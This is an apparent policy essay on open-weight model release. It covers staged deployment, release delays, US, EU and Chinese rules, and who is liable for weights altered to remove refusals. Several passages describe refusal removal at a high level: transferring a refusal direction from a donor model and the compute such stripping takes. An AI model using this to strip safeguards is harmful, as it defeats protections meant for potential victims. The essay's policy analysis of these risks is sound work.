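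Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way to watch for unexpected uses and revise the safeguards before an open release. A developer could begin with a small group of testers, move on to public hosted access and publish the weights last. If a serious problem appears before then, the developer can still withhold the weights.

### What a delay can achieve

Delaying a release prevents attackers from trying a borrowed direction on the target model, but only while the weights stay private. Every published alignment map requires activations from the target, so attackers can't fit one in advance. They can prepare everything else, including the donor's direction, the test requests and the software. Once the weights are out, the remaining work is no harder than it would have been on the original date. It may be easier, since removal methods could have improved and the developer might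 have released a smaller sibling that makes a good donor.

Z.ai's two-week wait before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 moved the date of the first stripped copy without making the refusals last any longer.

Delaying the release of weights can help by giving other people time to prepare. Suppose that each week, software makers with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws that the model can find. After two weeks, 81% of the flaws would be left for attackers, and after 26 weeks, about 6%. The 10% rate is invented, and in practice programmers keep adding flaws and many users put off updates. But fixing a flaw protects people even from a model without refusals, so preparation can work where refusal training fails.

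Some dangers take longer to prepare for than others. A company can repair a program in days, but a country may need years to improve its vaccine production or disease surveillance. Delaying a release by two weeks would help the company a little but would barely help the country prepare.

The gap between open and closed models limits how much a long delay can help defenders. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, holding back the weights for a year gives defenders only about four months' protection from open models. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. A developer that waits too long also risks publishing a model that nobody wants, so commercial pressure favors short delays.

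### The United States

No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, as 商傳媒 noted in September 2026. The main federal instrument is the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press.

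The White House showed companies the resulting framework on August 4. According to sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defined covered models as closed-source and excluded open models. The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exclusion, citing three people familiar with the policy.

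This may have changed. At the August meeting, officials told companies they were considering whether to add open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. But in early September 商傳媒 still described open models as outside the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the White House had not published the text, so outsiders couldn't check its scope.

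Leaving open models out of a pre-release review is odd from a safety point of view, because the review is the last chance to act on an open model, whereas a company can change a closed one after release. But a voluntary American scheme would mostly miss the leading open models anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that such a scheme was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

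Officials and lawmakers have considered other measures. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led framework (Nolan, 2026). Another bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

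### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content. Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation and information requirements, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

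The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires their developers to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Developers of the largest open-weight models therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

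Article 55 does not forbid open release or mention refusal removal. The safety chapter of the voluntary July 2025 code of practice calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. Refusals alone would be unlikely to meet that standard in open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues note that because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code stresses safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

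China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. A company that runs a chatbot there is responsible for its output, even if another company trained the model. The measures do not set a safety test for publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Chinese rules focused more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on the particular dangers of advanced models.

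### Responsibility for altered weights

Someone who uses a model stripped of its refusals to break into a computer is responsible for the crime, as they would be with any other tool. It is much harder to say what the developer, the person who removed the refusals and the site that hosts the modified model each owe the victim. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it difficult to establish who is accountable.

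Under the AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version, with duties limited to the modification. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. Removing refusals takes far less. The Anthropic team spent about 2,200 GPU hours on GLM-5.3. For comparison, DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU hours for training its V3 model in 2024, and a third of that is more than 900,000. By this measure, someone can change how a model responds to every harmful request without taking on any of a provider's duties.

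The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, however little computing the change took. A company that sells a model with its refusals removed could therefore have to compensate people for injuries or damaged property if a court found the model defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists.

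The original developer could reply that its model still refused when the company released it. But courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a claimant might argue that everyone knew people would remove the refusals. Whether this argument would succeed is uncertain, since the directive was not written with refusal removal in mind.

In 2025, the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would put responsibility on a company that courts can reach, even when the developer is abroad and the person who altered the weights is anonymous. It would not cover copies that people run on their own machines.

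Developers can write restrictions into their licenses, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the license. A license may help a developer sue an identifiable company that sells a stripped model, but it gives the developer no way to find a private user or restore the removed refusals.
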